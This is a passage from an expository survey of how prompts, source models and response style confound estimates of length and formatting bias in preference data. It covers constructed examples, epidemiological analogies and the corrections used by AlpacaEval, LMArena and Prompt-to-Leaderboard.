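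Bold text was positively associated with rater preference on eight of the nine tasks in the full analysis and on all 14 subjects that Zilinskas and colleagues compared, from +15% for education to +64% for politics and government. Many of the differences in size could be due to chance, because the smaller groups have wide intervals. Translation is the only task where bold might hurt, but its interval includes zero.

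Zilinskas and colleagues call the task analysis exploratory. They assigned prompts to tasks using keyword rules that they had not validated on these data, and about a third of the prompts matched no task. The full analysis contains 45 estimates and does not correct for multiple tests. If formatting had no association with votes on any task, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 17 did. Some association is very likely, but its cause is less clear because the estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers and not for whether each answer was correct. A model may format an answer better when it understands the request better.

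The figures from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) are less informative about how preferences differ between tasks. When LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place on hard prompts. But a model's rank on hard prompts also depends on how well it solves them, so this change isn't enough to show whether voters care more or less about style there. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for answer length and 0.029 for headings, but both are pooled across types of prompt.

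### Difficulty and surface cues

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its length, its formatting or how confident it sounds. Chen and colleagues connect this to the lens model, an older theory of judgement in which people use visible cues to infer qualities they can't observe directly, such as informativeness.

Difficulty would increase the weight raters put on such cues because it makes the content harder to check. Suppose a rater has two independent estimates of how much better one answer is than the other, one from checking the content and one from the length gap. The most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. Let the length estimate have an error variance of 4. If the content is easy to check, with an error variance of 1, length gets (1/4) / (1/4 + 1), or 20% of the weight. If the content is hard to check, with an error variance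 of 9, length gets (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/9), or 69%.

Relying on length in this way is reasonable as long as longer answers tend to be better, but on hard questions they may not be. In Su and colleagues' mathematics experiments, for example, incorrect answers were much longer on average than correct ones.

Several findings suggest that people reward cues they haven't checked. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to classify citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 in predicting votes, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.273. Voters had to open the cited page to tell the two apart, and many probably didn't.

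In the ratings Chen and colleagues analysed, people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to that perception. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

Neither study shows that people rely more on cues when answers are harder to check. The lower coefficient on length for factual lookups fits that idea, since a name or date is often easy to verify, but people also need fewer words for those answers. The greater weight on length in conversations about controversial topics also has two possible explanations. People may find those answers harder to judge, or they may want several viewpoints, which take more words. People did see longer answers as covering more viewpoints.

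The French votes offer another indirect comparison. After adjusting for length and language, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. The association with varied vocabulary changed much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This is what we would expect if people in longer conversations read more carefully, because a voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or may have received better answers.

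To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experimenter would need to show all raters the same prompt and answers and randomly vary how much time or expert help each one got. If raters with less time or help chose the longer answer more often, the prompt's other features couldn't explain it. Miroyan, Chen, Zilinskas and their colleagues all used votes or ratings collected without varying time or help.

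Reward models may rely on surface cues for a similar reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can't verify a mathematical solution by working through it, so it learns to score how detailed the solution looks. This argument is theoretical, and it is about models rather than people. If it is right, a reward model could learn to prefer detail in mathematics even from raters who checked every answer and chose only correct ones, provided the correct solutions in the data were also more detailed.

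## Both answers share one prompt, so how can the prompt still mislead?

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, any effect the prompt has on both answers equally cancels out. The prompt can still mislead in two ways. If different models wrote the answers, the type of prompt may determine both which model writes the longer answer and which writes the better one. And if the effect of length on preference varies between prompts, a single estimate of that effect for the whole dataset may be wrong for every prompt.

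### Ratings of single answers

The confounding is easiest to see when raters score answers one at a time. In this constructed example, they score 200 answers out of 5, half of them written for each of two types of prompt:

| Prompts | Short answers | Average score, short | Long answers | Average score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80 | 3.5 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Type 2 | 20 | 4.8 | 80 | 4.3 |
| Both types | 100 | 3.76 | 100 | 4.04 |

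Long answers score 0.5 points lower than short ones on each type of prompt, but 0.28 points higher in the pooled data. This happens because most of the long answers are for type 2 prompts, where answers of either length score higher. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, which *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* describes as an extreme form of confounding.

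The law of total covariance shows where the reversal comes from. Let L be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, let S be the score, and let x be the type of prompt. Then

Cov(L, S) = E[Cov(L, S | x)] + Cov(E[L | x], E[S | x]).

The first term measures how length and score vary together among answers to the same type of prompt. Within each type, L has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and long answers score 0.5 lower, so the covariance is −0.08. The second term measures how average length and average score vary together between types. From type 1 to type 2, the share of long answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the average score rises from 3.4 to 4.4, so the covariance is +0.15. The two terms add up to +0.07, and dividing by the overall variance of L, 0.25, gives the misleading lead of 0.28.

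### What pairing removes

Now let a rater compare two answers to the same prompt. Let D be the length of the first answer minus the length of the second, and let Y be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. The same law gives

Cov(D, Y) = E[Cov(D, Y | x)] + Cov(E[D | x], E[Y | x]).

Suppose one model wrote both answers and the rater sees them in random order. Swapping the answers turns D into −D and Y into 1 − Y, and both orders are equally likely. The average gap therefore equals its own negative, so E[D | x] = 0. The average label equals one minus itself, so E[Y | x] = 1/2. Both averages are the same for every prompt, so the between-prompt term is zero.

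This assumes that raters ignore the answers' position, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that raters may systematically favor the answer on the left. The average label would then differ from 1/2, perhaps by more on some prompts than on others. The between-prompt term would still be zero because the average gap is zero.

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the prompt's confounding effect from the constructed ratings. If the scores act as Bradley–Terry rewards, a long answer has a 38% chance of beating a short answer to the same prompt, for every type of prompt. Long answers therefore also win 38% of these comparisons in the pooled data.

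Epidemiologists use the same idea when they compare siblings. Siblings share much of their upbringing, so comparing them removes the influence of what they share, even if nobody has measured it. If exactly one of two siblings falls ill, then under a common model (conditional logistic regression) the probability that it was the first is σ(β(x₁ − x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are their exposures. This formula has the same form as the one for preferences, and the family's baseline risk cancels just as the shift c(x) does when two rewards are compared.

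Sibling studies also show that pairing can't remove confounders the pair doesn't share. *Moving beyond risk ratios in sibling analysis* lists the conditions under which a within-family comparison reveals a causal effect, and one is that the siblings share all unmeasured confounders. Two answers to the same prompt often fail this condition. For example, a false start can make one answer both longer and more likely to be wrong without affecting the other.

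Pairing can make such a problem worse. *Associations Between General and Specific Psychopathology Factors and 10-Year Clinically Relevant Outcomes* warns that studies of siblings who differ can amplify confounding that the siblings don't share. In a made-up example, the total variance in length is 100, and 4 of that is within prompts, about the share estimated earlier for chat answers. If false starts contribute −1 to the covariance between length and quality, they shift the slope of quality on length by −1/100, or −0.01, in pooled ratings, but by −1/4, or −0.25, among answers to the same prompt. The shift is larger because pairing removes the variation in length that comes from the prompt, so false starts account for more of what is left.

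Same-model pairs also provide little evidence about large differences in length. *Breast and bowel cancers diagnosed in people 'too young to have cancer'* notes that sibling comparisons concern differences of the size found between siblings, which are usually smaller than those in the population. Similarly, if a model's answers to a prompt rarely differ by more than 100 words, comparing them can't show how raters would react to 500 extra words.

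### Answers from different models

Many preference datasets compare answers from different models. In another constructed example, suppose raters compare models A and B equally often on coding and chat prompts and don't care about length. On coding prompts, A's answers are one unit longer (say, 100 words), and A wins 70% of the time because its code works more often. On chat prompts, the two models' answers are equally long, and each model wins half the time.

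An analyst who uses these data will estimate that each unit of extra length adds 0.85 to the log-odds that A wins, although the true effect of length is zero. The log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 when the gap is zero and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 when the gap is one unit. A reward model that learned this effect would give a chat answer with 100 words of padding a 70% chance of beating the same answer without the padding.

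Leaderboards often account for differences in ability by giving each model one overall strength, but this would not help here. The models are tied on chat, where there is no length gap, so the best fit gives them equal strength and attributes all of A's advantage on code to length.

Putting the answers in random order doesn't help either. If A's answer always comes first, the covariance between the gap and the label is 0.05, all of it between prompt types. Random order reduces the between-prompt term to zero but creates a covariance within coding prompts, where the first answer is now longer and better if A wrote it, and shorter and worse if B did. The overall covariance rises to 0.1, but the variance of the gap also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, so a linear regression gives the same false slope in both cases, 20 percentage points per unit. Differences between models stop biasing the comparisons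 within each prompt only if both answers come from a common source.

#### Labels that depend on the source

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built preference datasets in which the role of the source model is unusually clear. They took 60,000 prompts, sampled one answer to each from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, and used a reward model to pick the winner. About 70% of the winning answers came from Gemma. In another version, they always labelled Gemma's answer the winner.

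In that second version, the label depended only on which model wrote the answer, so the answer's style could not have affected it. But Gemma's answers differed consistently in style, including by having more emojis, and language models trained on the labels reproduced such differences. Training also lowered three of four benchmark scores for both of the models that Huang and Goyal report on in most detail. The prompt played no part in these labels, which shows that a difference between sources alone can make style falsely appear to affect the label.

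Researchers can sometimes reverse the length gap to estimate how much of a source's advantage is associated with length. In the follow-up to *JudgmentBench*, researchers made the worse of two legal documents longer than the better one and collected 300 new judgements. The preference for the better document fell substantially. Under a model that treats the two length orders symmetrically, about 66% of the better document's original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that share may still reflect a preference for quality, because a longer legal document can contain more careful detail.

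Without an intervention like this, it is hard to say what the extra length contributed. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares two models trained on curated examples, whose answers averaged 340 and 335 words, with a baseline model that averaged 152. The paper suggests that the extra length may be part of the intended improvement, but acknowledges that verbosity may have contributed to the results. It also argues that length doesn't explain the difference between the two curated models, because their averages are so close. This is plausible, but similar averages don't prove it, because one model could write more on some types of prompt and less on others. If it were also better where it wrote more, length would again appear to matter.

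#### Removing the false effect

To remove the false effect in the example of models A and B, an analyst has to let the difference in strength between them vary with the type of prompt. If the answers are in random order, splitting the data into coding and chat prompts isn't enough, because the longer coding answer still wins 70% of the time and the analyst can't see why without knowing which model wrote it.

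An analyst can separate the effect of length from skill only if the length gap varies within a type of prompt. If A's coding answers were always one unit longer than B's, no analysis could distinguish the effect of that unit from A's skill at coding. Suppose instead that their coding answers are equally long half the time and A's are two units longer the other half, and that A wins 70% of the comparisons in both cases. A statistical model that gives A and B a single overall strength each would still produce a false length effect of 0.29 per unit. But A's win rate on coding prompts doesn't change with the gap, so an analyst who allows a separate difference in strength on code will correctly estimate that length has no effect. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) calculates win rates using a related term, which lets a model's advantage vary with the difficulty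 of the instruction.

### One slope for every prompt

A single estimate can mislead even when one model wrote every answer and nothing else is confounded. In another constructed example, a dataset contains equal numbers of comparisons on two types of prompt. Each extra unit of length raises the difference in reward by 0.2 on type 1 and lowers it by 0.4 on type 2. The length gaps have a variance of 9 on type 1 and 1 on type 2.

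The slope of a linear regression is the covariance divided by the variance of the gap. Both quantities come entirely from within prompt types, because the average gap is zero on each. If pₖ is the share of comparisons on type k, vₖ is the variance of their length gaps and bₖ is the slope on that type, then

pooled slope = Σ pₖvₖbₖ / Σ pₖvₖ.

In the example, this is

[0.5 × 9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × (−0.4)] / [0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1] = 0.7 / 5 = +0.14.

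The effect averaged over comparisons is (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1, so the pooled slope has the wrong sign as an estimate of the average. Type 1 dominates the pooled slope because its gaps are larger, and larger gaps provide more information about a slope.

This weighting is a general property of regression. Juodis and Weidner (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*, give the formula for any single continuous variable and trace the result to Joshua Angrist's 1998 work. In *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024), Hazlett and Shinkre explain that the weights arise from fitting a model with one effect to data with several. If length had the same effect for every prompt, any weights would give the right answer.

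Preference labels usually call for logistic regression, where the formula is only approximate, but the error is small here. If the gaps are always three units on type 1 and one unit on type 2, and the slopes are in log-odds, logistic regression gives 0.137.

Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell (2022), in *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, show that the same thing happens with siblings. In one of their examples, the effect of an exposure varies between families and averages zero, but the usual analysis gives an effect of 0.4 because siblings' exposures differ more in families where the effect is positive. They point out that this can happen even if siblings' exposures differ in every family. In the extreme case, families whose siblings all have the same exposure get no weight. In preference data, prompts that demand a one-word answer would get almost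 no weight in an estimate of the effect of length.

The variance of length gaps differs between kinds of prompt. In Wang and colleagues' data, the lengths of Qwen's answers to the same prompt had more than twice the spread for long documents as for Python exercises. If the two distributions have similar shapes, the variance is about five times as large, so each comparison on a long document would have about five times as much weight as one on a Python exercise.

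#### Comparing length effects between datasets

Variance weighting makes it hard to compare length effects from different websites. *SciArena* (2025) describes a website where people vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. The site's pooled length coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. *SciArena* interprets the lower coefficient as a sign that the site's votes have less length bias.

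SciArena's voters may indeed care less about length, but the coefficients could differ even if all voters had the same preferences. In the constructed example, reducing the variance on type 1 from 9 to 1 changes the pooled slope from +0.14 to −0.10, although the slope on each type stays the same. The websites attract different questions, and the SciArena researchers put all answers into a standard format, which may have changed how much they differ in length. Comparing estimates for the same type of question on each website would be more informative.

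#### Correcting a reward with the pooled slope

A developer might try to remove length bias by subtracting 0.14 per unit of length, the pooled slope, from every reward. In the constructed example, this changes the slope on type 1 from 0.2 to 0.06 and the slope on type 2 from −0.4 to −0.54. The correction removes most of the reward for length on type 1 but makes the penalty for length on type 2 about a third larger.

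The corrected reward has no overall correlation with length, because 0.5 × 9 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 1 × (−0.54) = 0. The correction would therefore appear to have worked when checked on the whole dataset, and a training penalty on the overall correlation would not change these two slopes.

Corrections for several attributes at once can be harder to interpret. Juodis and Weidner note that the variance-weighting result holds for one variable at a time. With more than one, each coefficient can also include some of the other variables' varying effects. If raters like lists on some prompts and dislike them on others, the length coefficient in a regression that includes both length and lists may partly reflect that difference.

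### Confounding or effect modification?

The false effect of 0.85 comes from confounding. Length had no effect on the votes, but the type of prompt and the model that wrote each answer together influenced both the length gap and the chance of winning. The pooled slope of +0.14 comes from effect modification. Length did affect the votes within each type of prompt, and the estimates of +0.2 and −0.4 were correct, but averaging them into one slope was misleading because they have opposite signs.

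The pooled figure can help to distinguish confounding from effect modification. In an example from *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, smokers are 4 times as likely as non-smokers to have heart disease in the pooled data, but only 1.03 times as likely among people on a diet and 1.86 times as likely among everyone else. No weighted average of 1.03 and 1.86 can equal 4, so the pooled figure must be confounded. Diet also modifies the effect of smoking, since the two ratios differ. *The Problem of Confounding in Studies of the Effect of Maternal Drug Use on Pregnancy Outcome* describes a case of modification without confounding. The odds ratio linking a drug taken during pregnancy to a hip condition was 1.16 for boys and 0.83 for girls, and the figure for all infants would fall between these.

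The constructed examples fit this pattern. The pooled lead of 0.28 for long answers lies outside the range of the effects on each type, which are both −0.5. The false effect of 0.85 is also outside the range, since the true effect is zero on both code and chat. The pooled slope of +0.14 is inside the range, between −0.4 and +0.2. But a pooled figure inside the range may still be confounded, because a bias can be too small to move it outside. For odds ratios, the test is only approximate, because pooling groups with different baseline odds can move the ratio towards 1 even without confounding.

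Conditioning on the prompt can correct an estimate biased by confounding, provided that the analyst also accounts for which model wrote each answer. With effect modification, it replaces one average with a separate estimate for each type of prompt. Hazlett and Shinkre recommend methods that allow the effects to differ, such as estimating each group separately. An analyst who needs a single number can then weight the estimates by how common each type is, which gives −0.1 in the example. But a reward model has to score individual answers, and an average of −0.1 would have the wrong sign for type 1.

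Sjölander and colleagues note that researchers who compare siblings usually can't split families by the characteristics siblings share, because they haven't measured most of those characteristics. Preference datasets contain the full text of every prompt, so splitting them by features of the prompt is much easier. Splitting leaves less data for each estimate, and the analyst still has to choose which features to use.

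Whether a prompt counts as an effect modifier can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect, as *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification in terms of response types* explains. Suppose extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning on every prompt. On a prompt where an answer would otherwise win 50% of the time, the extra length raises its win rate to 62%, a gain of 12 percentage points. On a prompt where it would otherwise win 90% of the time, its win rate rises to 94%, a gain of only 4 points. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on the prompt when measured in win rates, but not in log-odds.

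#### The rater can differ between prompts

Raters can differ even when the type of prompt stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters with a dataset that contains two kinds of prompt. In the original data, raters judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness, and answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour for harmlessness. An expanded version adds artificial labels that apply the other standard to each kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the rater's standard matched the kind of prompt.

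In one experiment, three reward models were given the standard the rater used. When that standard always matched the prompt in training, all three scored just under 55% on new comparisons where it didn't match, barely better than guessing. They did better when the training data contained more mismatches. Both answers in every pair shared a prompt, but this wasn't enough for the models to separate the rater's standard from the kind of prompt. Similarly, if medical experts write most of the medical prompts in a dataset, a separate estimate for those prompts will mix the effect of the subject with the experts' taste for detail.

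#### Allowing for both problems in one regression

A regression can let both the models' strengths and the effects of the answers' attributes vary with the prompt. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does this for votes on scientific questions from SciArena. One of its regressions, which predicts an AI judge's votes, includes an overall strength for each model and an adjustment for each type of question. These adjustments address the kind of confounding in the example of models A and B. The slopes on several attributes of the answers also vary by type of question.

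A regression this flexible needs a lot of data. The same paper analyses a second dataset with only 169 observations and answers from two models. The most detailed regression of the human votes that this dataset could support had one adjustment for each of eight academic fields, with the effects of the attributes held the same across fields.

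## How do evaluations adjust for length and prompt, and when can the data support it?

Public evaluations rank language models by how often people or AI judges prefer their answers, so a developer can raise a model's rank by training it to write more. AlpacaEval and LMArena, two widely used evaluations, correct for this by including length in the regression that produces the ranking. Each regression gives length the same effect on every prompt it covers. Letting the effect vary would be more realistic but requires data in which similar prompts received answers of different lengths.

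### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A model's win rate on AlpacaEval is the average probability that the AI judge prefers its answer to the baseline's, taken over the benchmark's 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also wrote the baseline answers. The developers did not adjust for length at first, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could raise their win rates by giving longer answers, probably by more than human judges would have allowed. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what each win rate would be if the model's and the baseline's answers had the same length.

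They used a logistic regression with terms for the model, the length of its answer and the difficulty of the instruction:

P(m beats b | x) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ tanh(D/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

Here m is the evaluated model, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. The difference θₘ − θ_b measures how much stronger m is overall. D is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of D, and φₘ is the effect of length for model m. Because tanh flattens out, a length gap of one standard deviation adds 0.76φₘ to the log-odds and a gap of two adds only 0.96φₘ. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

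To estimate difficulty, Dubois and colleagues first fitted one regression to all the models together, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1. Here γₓ is the amount by which instruction x raises or lowers every model's log-odds of beating the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. It therefore measures how hard the instruction is for GPT-4 Turbo compared with other models, not how long or detailed an answer should be. They then kept these values of γₓ and estimated the other terms separately for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard wouldn't change the existing scores. For 120 models, slightly fewer than the leaderboard had, the method would estimate 1,165 parameters from 96,600 comparisons.

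The last step is to set D to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions:

corrected win rate = average over x of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ].

Suppose a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's in this scaled sense, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.5, φₘ = 1 and no effect of difficulty. The model's predicted win rate is then σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or 56%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

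#### What the correction assumes

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator and aim to estimate the part of the model's effect that does not pass through it. Every model answers the same 805 instructions, so no model gains by getting easier ones. They include instruction difficulty to make the estimate more precise, because it explains variation in the judge's preferences that would otherwise count as noise.

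An instruction can still affect both the length gap and the result for a particular model, as in the earlier example, where model A's coding answers were both longer and better than model B's. With B as the baseline and equal numbers of coding and chat instructions, A wins 70% of the coding comparisons and 50% of the chat comparisons, or 60% overall, and length doesn't affect these results. But if the other models don't share A's pattern, γₓ won't separate coding from chat, and the regression will attribute A's coding wins to length and lower its win rate to about 50%.

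The regression also has only one length coefficient per model, φₘ, so it assumes that extra length has the same effect on every instruction. If length helps a model on some instructions and hurts it on others, φₘ can be near zero, and the correction will barely change the score even though length affected every comparison.

Setting D to zero is also a choice. It compares each model with the baseline at equal length, whether the instruction calls for a sentence or an essay. Dubois and colleagues list this as a simplifying assumption.

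#### How well it worked

To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The results for other models were less consistent:

| Model | Concise, uncorrected | Detailed, uncorrected | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
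|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

*Win rates on AlpacaEval, from Dubois and colleagues.*

For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the correction narrowed the win-rate gap between the detailed and concise instructions only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grew slightly. The ratio of GPT-4's detailed win rate to its concise one fell more, from 2.5 to 1.6. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

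The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The higher correlation suggests that the AI judge had rewarded length more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because Chatbot Arena's ranking did not yet adjust for length.

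#### The objection that length is undefined

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many prompts have no definite expected length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. The paper tests the corrected win rate with a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. As the target length changed, the corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29%.

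A developer could therefore still gain about six points by choosing the right length. The result doesn't show how much of the gain is bias, because answers written to different length limits also differ in content. Either way, the score still depends on a choice of length that the prompts don't determine.

The paper instead added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval instructions, leaving out the three that already had one. The limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers, and that answer was also the baseline. Any answer over the limit lost automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo had the higher win rate, 55.0% to Llama 3 70B's 34.4%.

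This version makes it clear when an answer is too long. But it measures compliance with a stated maximum length as well as quality, and a model that does well on it may still misjudge how long an answer should be when the user gives no limit.

### Style control on LMArena

LMSYS introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds four features of the answers to the usual Bradley–Terry regression:

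P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + λ₃z₃ + λ₄z₄)

The β terms are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between the answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the λ terms are the effects of those differences. The length difference, z₁, is the gap in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers.

Length had the largest coefficient of the four. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. For example, if a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer may become both longer and more accurate, and the regression will attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length.

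AlpacaEval's correction gives each model its own length coefficient, while style control uses one for all models. Style control also has no term for the prompt, so the problem with models A and B can still arise.

#### Where it stands in 2026

The website, now called Arena, still uses style control. In mid-2026, the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public copy of the style-controlled text ranking lacked a recent model, and a staff member updated it. Arena's open-source ranking software comes with an example of the method. Other leaderboards make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that accounts for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

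According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its researchers noticed in August 2025 that style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat. They made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while they studied the difference.

Arena has also divided its rankings more finely. In November 2025 it added an Expert category for the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, and eight categories based on occupations. In June 2026, Arena (2026) announced separate rankings for different web development tasks, because overall rankings hid differences between models. Refitting the whole regression within a category would give that category its own style coefficients, but they would still be the same for every prompt in it, whether the user wants one line of code or an explanation of a whole program.

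A pooled coefficient can also change when the mix of prompts does. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. These conversations tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena added terms to correct for two biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. Neither correction lets the effect of style vary by prompt, so the new mix could change the style coefficients and therefore the ranking.

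### Rankings for a single prompt

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, developed a way to rank models separately for each prompt. They replaced the output layer of a language model with one that produces a strength for each of 130 models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Given a prompt x, it predicts that

P(B beats A | x) = σ(θ_B(x) − θ_A(x)).

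The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking is the special case in which θ is the same for every prompt. On held-out votes, this overall ranking predicted people's choices only slightly better than assigning equal chances to every outcome. The prompt-specific rankings improved on the overall ranking by several times that margin. In January 2025, the researchers used the predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. This system scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, while the best single model it could choose scored 1,364.

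Prompt-specific strengths solve the problem with models A and B, but the fitted statistical models contain no style terms. If a model wins on coding prompts only because its answers have more headings, it still gets a higher strength on those prompts. The system can't detect this because its input includes the prompt but not the answers.

The framework could accommodate a style term. Adding the length gap D to the regression would give

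P(B beats A | x) = σ(θ_B(x) − θ_A(x) + λ(x)D),

where the language model would predict the length effect λ(x) from the prompt along with the strengths. Frick and colleagues do not fit this version. As the methods stand, none of them lets the effect of style vary from prompt to prompt:

| Method | Does a model's strength vary with the prompt? | Does the effect of style vary with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
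| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Only with difficulty | No, one length effect per model |
| Arena's style control | No | No, one effect per feature in each fit |
| Prompt-to-Leaderboard | Yes | It has no style term |

### Overlap

Adding λ(x) to the formula would be easy, but estimating it requires overlap, meaning that every relevant combination of prompt type and response attribute occurs in the data. If a dataset has only short answers to factual questions, it can't show how raters would react to long ones. A regression will still produce an estimate for long answers, but that estimate will come from other prompts or from the assumed shape of the curve.

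Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the condition formally. To learn what raters would prefer without further assumptions, every prompt must have some chance of appearing with every possible pair of answers. No dataset of texts can come close to this, so they apply the condition to features of the text instead. Every combination of features of the prompt and the two answers must then have some chance of occurring. Even this weaker condition can nearly fail. For example, complete answers are seldom succinct, and questions about work seldom get informal replies. The user's hidden goal can also affect both the prompt and the label, in which case the condition must hold for each goal separately.

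Dubois and colleagues demonstrated a failure of overlap when they tried to game their own correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the full-length answers were all good, the regression predicted that the others would also have been good at full length, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φₘ reduced this to 12.2%.

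They also tried a simpler correction that averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones. The same trick raised that score by 40.8 percentage points. When one group contains very few answers, those few can determine half of the score.

#### Thin overlap

There can also be some overlap, but too little to be useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They calculated a reward for each answer, with a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on following instructions, and labelled the answer with the higher reward as the winner. They then trained reward models on the texts and labels, but not the scores.

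Each training set had 15,000 pairs of answers. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the gap in how well they followed instructions. The researchers tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on shifted pairs, in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
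|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

*Accuracy of reward models trained on UltraFeedback, from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar.*

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to the third row, which suggests a correlation this strong is not unusual. The correlation does not explain all of the difference between the columns, which is almost five points even when the correlation is zero. Shifted pairs are probably harder because their two leads partly cancel, leaving a smaller difference in reward.

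The correlation matters because a pair says little about the weights when one answer leads on both features. That answer wins whether the weights are ¼ and ¾ or the reverse. Only pairs in which each answer leads on one feature can distinguish the two possibilities. If the leads follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The share of informative pairs is 50% when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. A training set of 15,000 pairs would contain 7,500, about 4,400 or about 2,150 informative pairs, respectively.

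The same reasoning applies to length, although neither feature in this experiment is length and the labels come from a formula rather than raters. If longer answers are nearly always more complete, only the few pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete can show whether raters care about length or completeness.

A better training method can help when there is little overlap, but not when there is none. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, one of the three reward models was also trained to remove information about prompt type from its internal representation of the text. When the rater's standard matched the prompt type in 90% of the training data, this model scored 58.9% on mismatched comparisons, and a basic reward model scored 55.9%. When the standard always matched, the extra training gave no advantage.

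### Choosing a description of the prompt

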